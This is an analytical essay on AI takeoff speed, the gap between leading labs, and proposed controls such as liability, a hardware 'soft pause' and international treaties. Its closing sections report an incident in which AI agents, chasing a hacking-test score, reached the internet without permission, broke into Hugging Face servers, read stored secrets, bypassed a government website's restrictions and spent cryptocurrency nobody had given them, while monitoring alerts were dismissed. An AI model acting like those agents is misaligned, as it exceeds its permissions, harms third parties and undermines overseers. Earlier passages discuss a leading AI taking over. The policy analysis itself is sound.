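Buterin described the weakness in his own position a year before Kokotajlo did. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that any political theory based on human history would imply that many rival AIs are better than one, but that with superintelligence this balance could easily be unstable because one AI might pull far ahead. Whether one AI would pull ahead depends on the shape of growth.

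Suppose a follower reaches each level of capability *d* months after the leader. If capability doubles every *m* months, the leader is always ahead by the same ratio:

ratio = 2^(d/m)

If capability doubles every seven months, the leading system is about 1.8 times as capable as one six months behind. If it doubles every four months, the ratio is about 2.8. Faster growth makes the ratio larger, but at a constant growth rate the ratio does not increase over time.

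In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve approaches infinity at a definite date, the singular point. If *r* is the number of months left before that date, the leader's capability is proportional to 1/r and the follower's to 1/(r + d). Dividing one by the other gives

ratio = 1 + d/r

The same lag then becomes more and more serious as the date approaches.

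| Months left before the singular point | Follower two weeks behind | Three months behind | Six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.02 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.08 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 7 |

No real system becomes infinitely capable, so the formula describes only the approach to whatever limit applies. It also assumes that the follower stays the same amount of time behind, although the leader might sabotage its pursuers and they might copy its methods. Still, it helps explain how Buterin and Kokotajlo can disagree so much about the same six-month lead. With two years left, the follower has 80 percent of the leader's capability and can plausibly defend itself, but with one month left it has only a seventh.

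Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, such as an algorithm that makes one company's AI a hundred times more capable overnight. Even a competitor only days behind would face an opponent a hundred times stronger until it caught up. He feared that the leader would use that time to find the next improvements first and "take over everything". He asked whether competitors would really stay close to each other in such an unpredictable environment.

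The same arithmetic applies to factories and robots, which Davidson argues are slow to build. If the number of robots doubles every year, a company six months behind has about 70 percent as many as the leader. If the number doubles every month, it has less than 2 percent. Davidson's optimism therefore depends on physical production continuing to grow slowly even when superintelligent machines plan it, whereas Kokotajlo expects an industrial explosion.

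### Which kind of growth 2026 resembles

Epoch AI's index of general ability has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to data it published in September 2026. If every point represents the same percentage gain in capability, a straight line on the index means exponential growth, in which the leader's capability stays the same multiple of a follower's. The trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete is more worrying. Buterin wrote in July 2025 that this length was doubling roughly every seven months, and in June 2026 Anthropic estimated that it was doubling roughly every four. A shorter doubling time means that growth was faster than exponential over that period, but two estimates are not enough to tell whether the doubling time will keep shrinking.

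Runaway growth would be most likely if AI systems did the research that improves AI. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. The figure measures AI's share of the work, not how much faster the research goes.

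Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate the strength of this feedback. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. In the version of their model that they compare with real data, this happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

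- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort;
- the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI;
- the gain in AI capability that comes from better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues put the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. Epoch AI's work implies about 6.5 for the third. For the product to reach 1, the second would have to be at least 0.15, meaning that one more point on Epoch AI's index must raise research productivity by 15 percent. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. That makes the product about 0.6, too low for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they add that the 9 percent has been rising.

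They acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the inputs. One estimate they cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the observed 9 percent would already exceed it. Effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The result is some evidence against a runaway process so far, but it could be wrong in either direction.

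Observers also might not notice when AI progress becomes self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how feedback speeds up AI research while the growing difficulty of that research slows it down. In that model, a system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. A steady trend on Epoch AI's index is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Self-amplification can also end once further improvements become hard enough to find.

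Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress may also stall for lack of experimental computing power, data or human judgement. They expect "growth spurts" in which AI improves some parts of its own training until the remaining parts limit further progress. A spurt could still give one company a decisive lead of a few months.

They also distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that matter to the economy. An acceleration might be confined to tasks whose results are easy to check, including much of coding and mathematics. This would partly support Davidson, because AI could advance rapidly at research while factories grew at roughly their usual pace. But easily checked tasks also include parts of hacking, where an attack either works or fails. Buterin's second condition, that the leading AI cannot disable everyone's defences at once, might then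 become harder to meet well before anyone had built a robot army.

### How close the leading companies are

New models top the rankings every few months, but this matters to Buterin's argument only if the lead also passes between companies. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place in early September 2026, and Anthropic led by the end of the month. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the top score that month. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that in November OpenAI's next version was level with Anthropic's latest Claude Fable on Epoch AI's index and three points behind it on Artificial Analysis's. Neither company had a lasting lead on both indexes.

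Kokotajlo said that having companies roughly this close together would make him more optimistic, although he wanted the closeness to last through an intelligence explosion and wanted one of the companies to have an aligned AI. Public rankings also leave out models that companies have not yet released. If the delay before release is anything like the three to nine months Kokotajlo once guessed, a company could be much further ahead than it appears.

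The gap is larger for everyone outside the leading companies. The best open models trailed closed ones by about four to seven months in 2026, depending on the test. Under hyperbolic growth, a lag of that size would be manageable two years before the singular point and close to hopeless in the final month. Buterin wants powerful AI to spread so that countries and cities can defend themselves, which requires this second gap to stay small too.

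Sharing research narrows these gaps but may also speed up the whole field. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that improvements shared between organisations can make the field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. A company that stopped sharing might then be unable to pull ahead of the others, which favours decentralization. But one careful company could not stop the acceleration by slowing down, and everybody would have less time to build defences. Buterin partly recognizes this tension. He wants technology to spread so that power stays balanced, but he denies that openness alone makes it good to speed up frontier AI.

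### Keeping people in charge of their defenders

Even if aligned AIs held off a rogue one, people would depend on those AIs. Buterin has proposed two ways to limit this dependence. One, reported by EconoTimes, is a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights between several jurisdictions so that no organisation held all of them. This could prevent a government or company from secretly using the model alone. It would not make the model aligned, and a persuasive AI could try to win over each jurisdiction.

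His more ambitious hope is that people will become superintelligent by gradually merging with AI through brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine. He told 80,000 Hours that people would otherwise end up as pets with no say in the future, even if AI neither killed nor oppressed them. Wiblin objected that dangerous AI might be only five or ten years away, which is probably too soon for such devices. He also doubted that a human part would help, since someone who wanted to fly quickly from New York to London would not build an aeroplane around a bird. Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify, whereas intelligence depends heavily on social skills that people have evolved, and that AI already learns from material that people made. He accepted that competition might still favour machines with no human part.

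The computer scientist Boaz Barak offers a less exotic plan, which Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* describes as using AI to monitor and control other AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. This is close to what Kokotajlo says must happen, and it would give Buterin's defenders the ally they need. But Barak thinks the present path leads quickly to loss of control. His plan would need a limit on how fast AI advances, and by Mowshowitz's account, Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

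## The forms of control these writers accept

Barak knows no good way to limit the speed of AI, but Buterin had sketched one in January 2025. In *d/acc*, Buterin says the most compelling objection to his first essay came from people who worry about AI safety. They argued that building defences would be a good answer if strong AI were fifty years away. But they said it might be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that, so the world would also have to "slow down the bad". Buterin admitted that he had offered only vague appeals on that point, and asked what regulation he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence possibly five years off.

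Toner accepts some controls too. Both writers therefore need a reason why their exceptions would not grow into the control regime they oppose.

### Toner's frontier measures

Toner wants some friction before companies openly release their most advanced models, and she supports export controls as a way to limit how many countries can build the largest clusters. She is also "intrigued" by research on chips with built-in reporting, though she has no firm view of it and says such features need much more technical work. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted to build checks into firmware, the basic software inside a chip, to keep AI away from terrorists. Toner is pessimistic about that use but thinks similar features could help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI.

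Export controls have the same strength and weakness. A terrorist group could get by with a few chips, including old ones without the checks, but a government that wanted to break an agreement on frontier AI would have to divert a huge number, which is much harder to hide.

Toner gives no schedule for these measures, but she writes that nonproliferation is the wrong approach "especially on any timeframe longer than a couple of years", which suggests roughly how long she would want the friction to last.

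### Liability, including for the owners of hijacked machines

Buterin prefers liability rules, which let victims sue the people responsible for damage. He came to this view after considering SB 1047, a failed California bill from 2024. The bill would have required safety tests from developers who spent more than $100 million training a model, or $10 million adapting one, and made them liable if they took too little care. Critics called it a threat to open source. Buterin disagreed, because even Meta's Llama 3 probably fell below the threshold, but he thought the bill was too specific to AI development at the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million, and with newer models, costs were shifting from training to use.

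A general liability rule mentions no particular technology, so it does not go out of date in the same way. Buterin thinks liability on users gives the best incentives, because they decide what to do with a model. The threat of a lawsuit would make them prefer AI that responds to their intentions, which he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", over systems that pursue goals of their own. He also thinks that placing liability close to the point of use has the fewest harmful side effects, because companies would have less reason to close their models, check customers' identities or block whole regions.

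One objection to holding users liable is that many could not pay for a catastrophe and some are anonymous. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company has money and would demand products that keep it out of court. He accepts that this may not be enough, so he would also hold deployers (companies that offer a model as a service) and developers liable. For developers, he describes a kind of tax on control. A company may build something it does not control, but if it keeps control, it must use a share of that control, say 20 percent, for public purposes.

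His most unusual idea is to make people liable if an AI takes over their equipment, for instance by hacking it, and uses it to do catastrophic harm. Owners and operators of computers and biological laboratories would then have a reason to secure them. This measure fits d/acc best because it pushes the whole world to build defences without anyone deciding who may develop AI.

The weakness of liability is that a court cannot collect more than the owner has. Suppose a water company could spend $1 million to cut the chance of a hijacking that does $1 billion of damage from 2 percent to 1 percent. The spending would prevent $10 million of expected damage. But if the company is worth only $50 million, that is the most it can lose, so the spending would reduce its own expected loss by only $500,000, and it would rationally leave its machines as they are. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem,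 because an insurer would demand better security before taking on the risk.

Buterin concedes that liability does not reach militaries and other actors "above the law". He also warns against imposing it everywhere, because small innovators need freedom from lawsuits. Liability does little against the worst outcomes, because nobody can sue after an extinction. It works well when the threat of paying for moderate disasters also leads people to prevent extreme ones.

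### The soft pause

If Buterin became convinced that the world needed a more forceful measure, he would choose a "soft pause", meaning the ability to cut the computing power available worldwide by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of work with wartime urgency could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

One way to build it would be to make owners register their hardware and verify its location, but Buterin prefers a cryptographic method. Manufacturers would put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices. Once a week the hardware would need signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, and it would stop if any signature were missing. The same signatures would apply to every machine in the world, so the bodies could not keep one country's data centres running without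 keeping everyone's running.

Buterin offers several reasons for this design:

- Until the critical moment, the ability to pause would cost developers little.
- Leaving out consumer hardware means that nobody has to put kill switches in laptops or force draconian rules on small countries.
- In every generation of AI so far, quality has depended heavily on computing power, so he expects the method to survive changes in technology. A 10- to 100-fold cut could decide whether humans win a fast struggle against a runaway AI.
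- Having to go online every week for a signature is annoying, and he expects that to create strong pressure against extending the scheme to consumers.
- A law ordering companies to shut down could exempt the military, whereas hardware that accepts only universal signatures makes exemptions difficult.

Buterin still calls liability and the soft pause "only temporary stopgaps", meant to buy time for secure software, clean air and the other defences of d/acc. He estimates that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today, and neither measure works well on laptops.

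Five years may be too long or too short, depending on whether the laptop is running a model or training one. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips to train but only a few to run. At the upper figure, a laptop as powerful as one such chip could train the model in the same time only if the computation required fell 100,000-fold, or tenfold a year for five years. Laptops could run a finished model much sooner.

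Better algorithms would also make a pause less effective over time. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If that continued during a pause, developers would make up for the lost computing power after the times shown in the table.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Time to undo a 90% cut | Time to undo a 99% cut |
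|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

The pause would probably last longer than this, because researchers would have far fewer chips for testing their ideas. But a 90 percent cut is enough for Buterin's two-year pause only at the slow end of the range. He would need a cut closer to 99 percent, or a limit on research, which he does not propose.

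### A principle for the exceptions

Four conditions recur in Toner's and Buterin's reasons for accepting control, though neither states a general rule. The control should be temporary, cover only frontier AI, apply equally to everyone and be hard to extend. The table applies these conditions to each measure.

| Measure | Temporary | Frontier only | Equal for all | Hard to extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
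| Friction before open release | Apparently, up to a couple of years | Yes | Only if companies everywhere adopt it | Only while it stays voluntary |
| Export controls on chips and chip-making machines | No fixed end | Yes, if aimed at large clusters | No | No, officials can lengthen the list |
| Hardware checks for a US-China agreement | For as long as the agreement lasts | Yes, if limited to large clusters | Yes, for the two countries | Uncertain |
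| Liability | No | No | Militaries largely escape it | No |
| Soft pause | Meant for one to two years | Yes, industrial hardware | Yes | Yes, to consumer devices |

Liability meets none of the four conditions, yet it is the least controversial item in the table because it requires nobody's permission. People act first and answer for the damage later, which also suits Postrel's rules. The conditions therefore make sense only for prior restraints, which stop people before they have done anything wrong.

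Export controls are the main difficulty, and the two writers disagree about them. Buterin says such controls reflect a philosophy of "we trust our side, but not the other side". He criticizes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wants the United States to race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to limit its computing power. Buterin thinks this could combine the faults of a race with those of centralization. If the world has to limit people, he would rather limit everyone equally.

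Toner could answer that equality between an accountable government and an autocracy is a poor goal, and she opposes frontier clusters in the Gulf for this reason. That view is defensible, but it replaces a neutral rule with a judgement about whom to trust, and people who judge differently, in Beijing for example, have no reason to accept it.

### Whether a global off-switch is central power

The three signatory bodies in Buterin's scheme could stop nearly all the world's industrial AI, which would give them great but narrow power. Unlike a licensing board, which chooses who may build and can favour its friends, they could not give anyone an AI that others lacked.

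Because all three signatures are required, any one body could halt everything by refusing to sign. If each body had a 0.1 percent chance in any week of failing to sign because of a strike, a hack or a mistake, the chance of an accidental worldwide halt would be about 14 percent a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would lower that to about 1 in 6,000 a year, but a deliberate pause would then need two bodies to agree on the danger.

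A body could also use the threat of refusal to extract concessions. Equal treatment offers some protection, since a government that pushed a signatory into refusing would lose its own data centres too. But the loss would fall mostly on the United States, where most of the advanced clusters are, so a country with few industrial chips could make the threat with little to lose.

Nothing in the design, as Buterin describes it, ends the pause after two years either. A body that kept refusing could make it permanent. Hardware that restarted automatically after a fixed time would solve that problem, but a reckless developer could then wait out the pause.

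The chips outside the scheme may matter most. An army that secretly kept 1 percent of the world's computing power on unmarked hardware would normally be a minor player, but if the pause shut off everything else, it would have the largest running AI cluster on earth. Vitalik Buterin recognized this danger in July 2025. He wrote that a treaty on the most advanced hardware was probably the least intrusive and most robust way to slow risky AI, but that the world must refuse the exemptions that "military-adjacent actors" would push for.

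The soft pause is a form of central power, but it is less useful to a would-be dictator than a licence system or a single world project. It would still need strict inspections, including of military sites, to keep anyone from profiting from hidden clusters.

### Barnett's closing window

Toner and Buterin both assume that governments can tighten control later if they have to. Barnett doubts this and lists 15 developments that could take the option away. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. He puts progress in algorithms and the release of a dangerous model in the first group, and the spread of chips to places where nobody can track them in the second.

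Barnett thinks governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model. He includes models that cannot do great harm themselves but could help build one that can. He wants action before training because a finished model needs so few chips to run and copies are easy to hide. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A company that deleted a model could not prove to a rival government that it had kept no copy.

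There may also be no clear warning. Nobody knows how far chips can spread, or how capable a system must become, before control is no longer possible. Barnett therefore advises governments to preserve the option of control now.

The hardest objection to Toner and Buterin's position is that the decentralized approach they favour may make the controls they hold in reserve unusable. The friction Toner accepts delays an open release, but once a company has published a dangerous model, no later treaty can recall it. Buterin wants AI capability to spread so that no one gets too far ahead, yet his off-switch reaches only industrial hardware.

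The soft pause also has to be prepared in advance. If manufacturers equipped only new chips for it, the older ones would keep running. If the world's stock of industrial AI chips doubled every year and none were retired, equipped chips would make up 90 percent of the stock after about 3.3 years and 99 percent after 6.6. A government that ordered the scheme only when it saw a crisis coming would get almost nothing from it, unless it could also find and refit existing chips.

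Toner's essay on adaptation buffers, which predates Barnett's paper, contains a partial reply to it. A limit on computing power turns into a fixed-capability target over time, because the danger stays the same while the computing power needed to produce it falls. Barnett agrees with the premise. He writes that such limits would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. He concludes that governments would also have to restrict AI research to hold progress back for more than a few months, which is the kind of expanding control that Toner fears.

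The lack of a visible threshold also weakens his argument. If nobody can tell when the window will close, nobody can tell how much a particular restriction helps to keep it open, and the advice to act early applies indefinitely.

Still, a dynamist could accept much of what Barnett recommends for the present. He wants governments to know where the chips are, require reports on capabilities and incidents, protect whistleblowers and share information with rivals. None of these measures stops anyone from building AI. A dynamist would find it harder to accept his proposal to restrict small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent computing power from large data centres. They would then depend on a few companies that could cut them off, whereas Buterin wants people to have AI that runs on their own machines. Barnett also admits that his kind of monitoring may not directly help a regime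 based on liability, which he groups with approaches that accept considerably less safety.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes in full the regime that Barnett wants to keep possible. Barnett and three coauthors, all from MIRI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people went on using existing AI.

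The treaty would measure training runs by their total number of arithmetic operations:

- It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would be free.

Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence, so inspectors would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to advance the technology.

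Scher and his co-authors say they dislike the research ban, but their plan depends on it. They estimate that better algorithms cut the necessary computing power threefold each year. Without the ban, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall just as fast to keep the same level of safety, and it would reach a single chip in about two and a half years. Officials would then have to check home computers, which they doubt is feasible and consider morally undesirable.

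They also answer the case for adaptation. They think it "overwhelmingly likely" that superintelligence would produce at least one catastrophic technology that is too difficult to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, as they accept it may in cybersecurity, attackers could have the advantage for a time. The slow repairs after Project Glasswing support this point about timing. The claim about a catastrophic technology resembles Bostrom's black ball, and nobody can test it in advance.

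The treaty's proponents concede that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but they think the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they expect that a private company would probably build superintelligence with little oversight, and that perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that people would be freer without a treaty. The proposal still fails most of the conditions that make the soft pause tolerable. It could last for decades, it covers clusters far below the frontier, and two governments would run the council in charge.

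### Plan A

In July 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a rival design, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*. Like *AI 2027*, it is a detailed scenario, but it describes what its authors think governments should do. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. Companies keep training models under a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the greatest human experts, then spend about ten years using those systems to solve alignment.

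Plan A takes the fear of concentrated power more seriously than most control proposals. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that publishing methods would let new companies enter the field, making AI more like the car industry than a near-monopoly. Countries could also keep their own regulators, since each could see what the others were doing.

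But Barnett's argument also applies to Plan A, because the plan deliberately creates models that could help build dangerous ones. The plan relies on keeping the models it creates inside secure data centres whose connections are so slow that stealing the weights over the network would take decades.

The plan's supporters also acknowledge that such a deal would be fragile. Alexander, a co-author, points out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in 2026. He reports an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, and puts the risk from a covert project at around 20 percent. He gives a well-executed Plan A a 95 percent chance of leading to a great future, against 20 percent with no slowdown, but the 95 percent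 figure depends on events going as planned.

If the risk of breakdown stayed constant, a two-year agreement would have an 87 percent chance of lasting, and a thirty-year halt like the one MIRI has in mind would have about a 13 percent chance. These guesses come from advocates of control, and they are one of the better arguments for Buterin's preference for short measures. A failed deal could also leave the world worse off, because the chips that both countries built in the meantime would make a new race faster. Plan A would address this by putting America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada, where each side could destroy its own machines before the other seized them.

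Plan A is designed to be temporary and treats the two leading powers alike, but it gives other countries little real say. Its controls would also be easy to extend. Alexander explains that the governments would confine AI-driven economic growth to special zones monitored by all parties, because runaway growth could start another arms race. Controls that began with chips would then cover much of the economy.

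*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on a web forum, welcomes the openness but objects that the deal has no decision procedures. A reader of Astral Codex Ten similarly asked who would adjust the ceiling, and what would stop that person or committee from using it to create artificial scarcity and get rich.

A passage from Narayanan and Kapoor challenges Toner and Buterin as much as Kokotajlo. They concede that open release could make a superintelligence harder to contain, but argue that nonproliferation makes ordinary risks worse by concentrating the market, so they think compromise between the two views of AI is unlikely to work. The soft pause partly avoids this dilemma because it favours no company and leaves the market as it was. Friction before open release does not, because it protects the companies that already sell closed models.

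### The calls to slow down in 2026

On July 29, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the workers were asking Washington in a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", to help build a plan for slowing AI down. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic endorsed the petition and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it.

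Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one reason for the petition that could have come from Toner's essay, that pacing would give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". Other signatories were worried about loss of control. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival required coordination to slow the race.

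In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, though progress would "still seem fast". He did not sign the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, and he still opposes a halt. His first step is to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek a worldwide arrangement. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it does not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

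Toner seems not to have published a response to either call. Judging by her existing positions, she would support the outside evaluators and the chip restrictions, and she would probably ask what society would do with the extra time. In June, Howard had already rejected any attempt to slow AI's self-improvement, so his position conflicts with both calls.

Buterin's earlier writing gives him reasons both to approve of Amodei's plan and to doubt it. He thinks superintelligence is safer if it arrives later, and he supports more transparency in AI companies. But the plan starts unequally, with an agreement among leading companies in one group of countries. Those companies would also be deciding how fast their smaller domestic competitors might catch up. Amodei concedes that some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support.

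The American lead also looks too short for the plan. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two before models reach critical levels, but Scher and his co-authors estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Moving at half speed would use up that lead in a year and also gain six months. Unless chip restrictions lengthen the lead, gaining the rest of the time Amodei wants depends on China agreeing to slow down too.

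## What correction by trial and error requires, and the record so far

A slowdown helps only if people use the extra time to find and repair mistakes. Writers who oppose central control depend on this even more, because they expect society to handle AI by correcting errors as they appear. None of them lists what has to go right, but their arguments need five conditions:

1. Society survives the error with its institutions in good enough shape to respond. Postrel's examples of failure, such as an online game whose money supply grew fivefold overnight, all meet this condition. Toner knows that an AI disaster might not, so she wants society to prevent the catastrophes that would end dynamism.
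2. Somebody who can act on the error notices it. Toner assumes this when she supports transparency laws, audits and whistleblower protection.
3. People trace the error to its cause. Nielsen makes this explicit for markets, which he thinks supply safety well when customers can see what harmed them.
4. People repair the cause before a worse error arrives. Toner's adaptation buffer measures whether they have time, and Buterin wants to speed up defence so that they do.
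5. The repair lasts. Buterin assumes this when he predicts that cybersecurity will end up favouring defenders. Nielsen is less hopeful, since he thinks every civilization has to solve the problem of safety repeatedly.

The race between repairs and worse errors comes down to a simple inequality:

N + T + R < G

N is the time people take to notice an error, T the time to trace it, R the time to repair it, and G the gap before a worse one. Slow noticing is especially harmful. If a company's AI systems make the same mistake ten times a month and nobody notices for three months, about thirty cases will have occurred by then. Rapid progress in AI also shortens G, because the same mistake does more damage when a more capable system makes it.

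### Thompson's challenge to "normal technology"

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson called Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay one of the wisest pieces about AI, and he thinks the economic evidence so far fits it. He then asked what would follow if they were wrong. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but they didn't turn themselves into fighter jets or viruses, whereas AI may learn to build its own successors.

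Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say Thompson believes that AI's abilities emerge in ways that surprise even its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They complain that he doesn't specify which restrictions he wants.

They also concede that their argument about AI's slow spread through the economy does not apply to misuse, because an attacker can use a new tool at once. Their case on misuse therefore depends on the offence-defence balance and on resilience.

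They define an "extraordinary" intervention by three features: it restricts people because of expected harms that have not yet happened, it limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. An intervention need not have all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

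A compulsory licence for open-weight models would be precautionary and would burden developers who had harmed nobody. If a president imposed it by emergency order, it would also bypass the legislature. Buterin's soft pause would also be precautionary and would stop such developers, though governments could adopt it through an ordinary treaty. Narayanan and Kapoor consider American export controls on chips a modest intervention.

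The definition makes Thompson's choice between normal and abnormal a question of degree, but it leaves his worry about surprise unresolved. A government that waits for demonstrated harm is relying on the first harm being survivable. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they offer no rule for dangers that could be catastrophic the first time they occur.

Their positive argument is that "nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint", while resilience spreads defences across society. They add that a society relying on the chokepoint would suffer more when it gave way, because it would have neglected its other defences. Their main example is the early internet. Computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. People responded with better browsers, faster software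 fixes and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting who could use a computer.

The internet's history is good evidence that decentralized correction can work after damaging errors. It is weaker evidence about errors that kill millions of people. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that government action might have reduced the harm while defenders were catching up.

They argue that governments have invested so little in resilience because "we are not great at normal policymaking." Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and somebody to pass warnings on to hospitals and small businesses. The American government struggles with all of this because it has accumulated veto points and procedures for decades. Restricting AI companies looks easier, since a president can do it alone and the companies bear most of the burden.

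This admission considerably weakens the case for adaptation, which compares the real defects of nonproliferation with a kind of resilience that governments have mostly not built. That resilience is harder to build because public goods are usually hard to fund. The admission helps advocates of control less than it might seem, though, because a government that can't organize software repairs for its hospitals may also be bad at tracking chips and inspecting laboratories for decades.

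### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself. The breach was OpenAI's worst accident, and the company later identified its start as a step one agent took two days after Thompson's essay appeared. The dates below come mainly from CyberScoop, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

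| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | Earliest behaviour that OpenAI later linked to the break-in |
| By May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| July 4 | OpenAI shuts down an internal service that agents had compromised |
| July 7 | Testing resumes |
| July 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face peaks |
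| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI finds that its agents were responsible and says so publicly |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |
| September 20 | A research model gets limited internet access during training |
| September 25 | OpenAI's wider pause becomes public |
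| Late September | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 1 | Training resumes |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |
| November 17 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

Society survived this error easily. According to Axios, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face said the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models that other developers download, The Record reported.

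Critics of adaptation can fairly say that luck played a part. The agents were trying to score well on a test of hacking skill. If they had been trying to spread harmful code, the same access might have helped them reach many of Hugging Face's users. But Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents deserve some credit for detecting and stopping the intrusion.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

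OpenAI did not learn of the attack until about a week after it happened, but its staff had seen earlier signs. In May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, eleven days before the main attack began, on-call staff traced an alert to the same message board and decided the test didn't need to stop. The company later admitted that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

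Part of the reason is that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company did not monitor every training run or test in which models used tools. The people who had to judge whether an alert was serious also got it wrong.

Other incidents came to light even more slowly. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI's public list contained 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent bypassed a government website's restrictions and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, on June 26, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that nobody had given it, and OpenAI discovered this in September.

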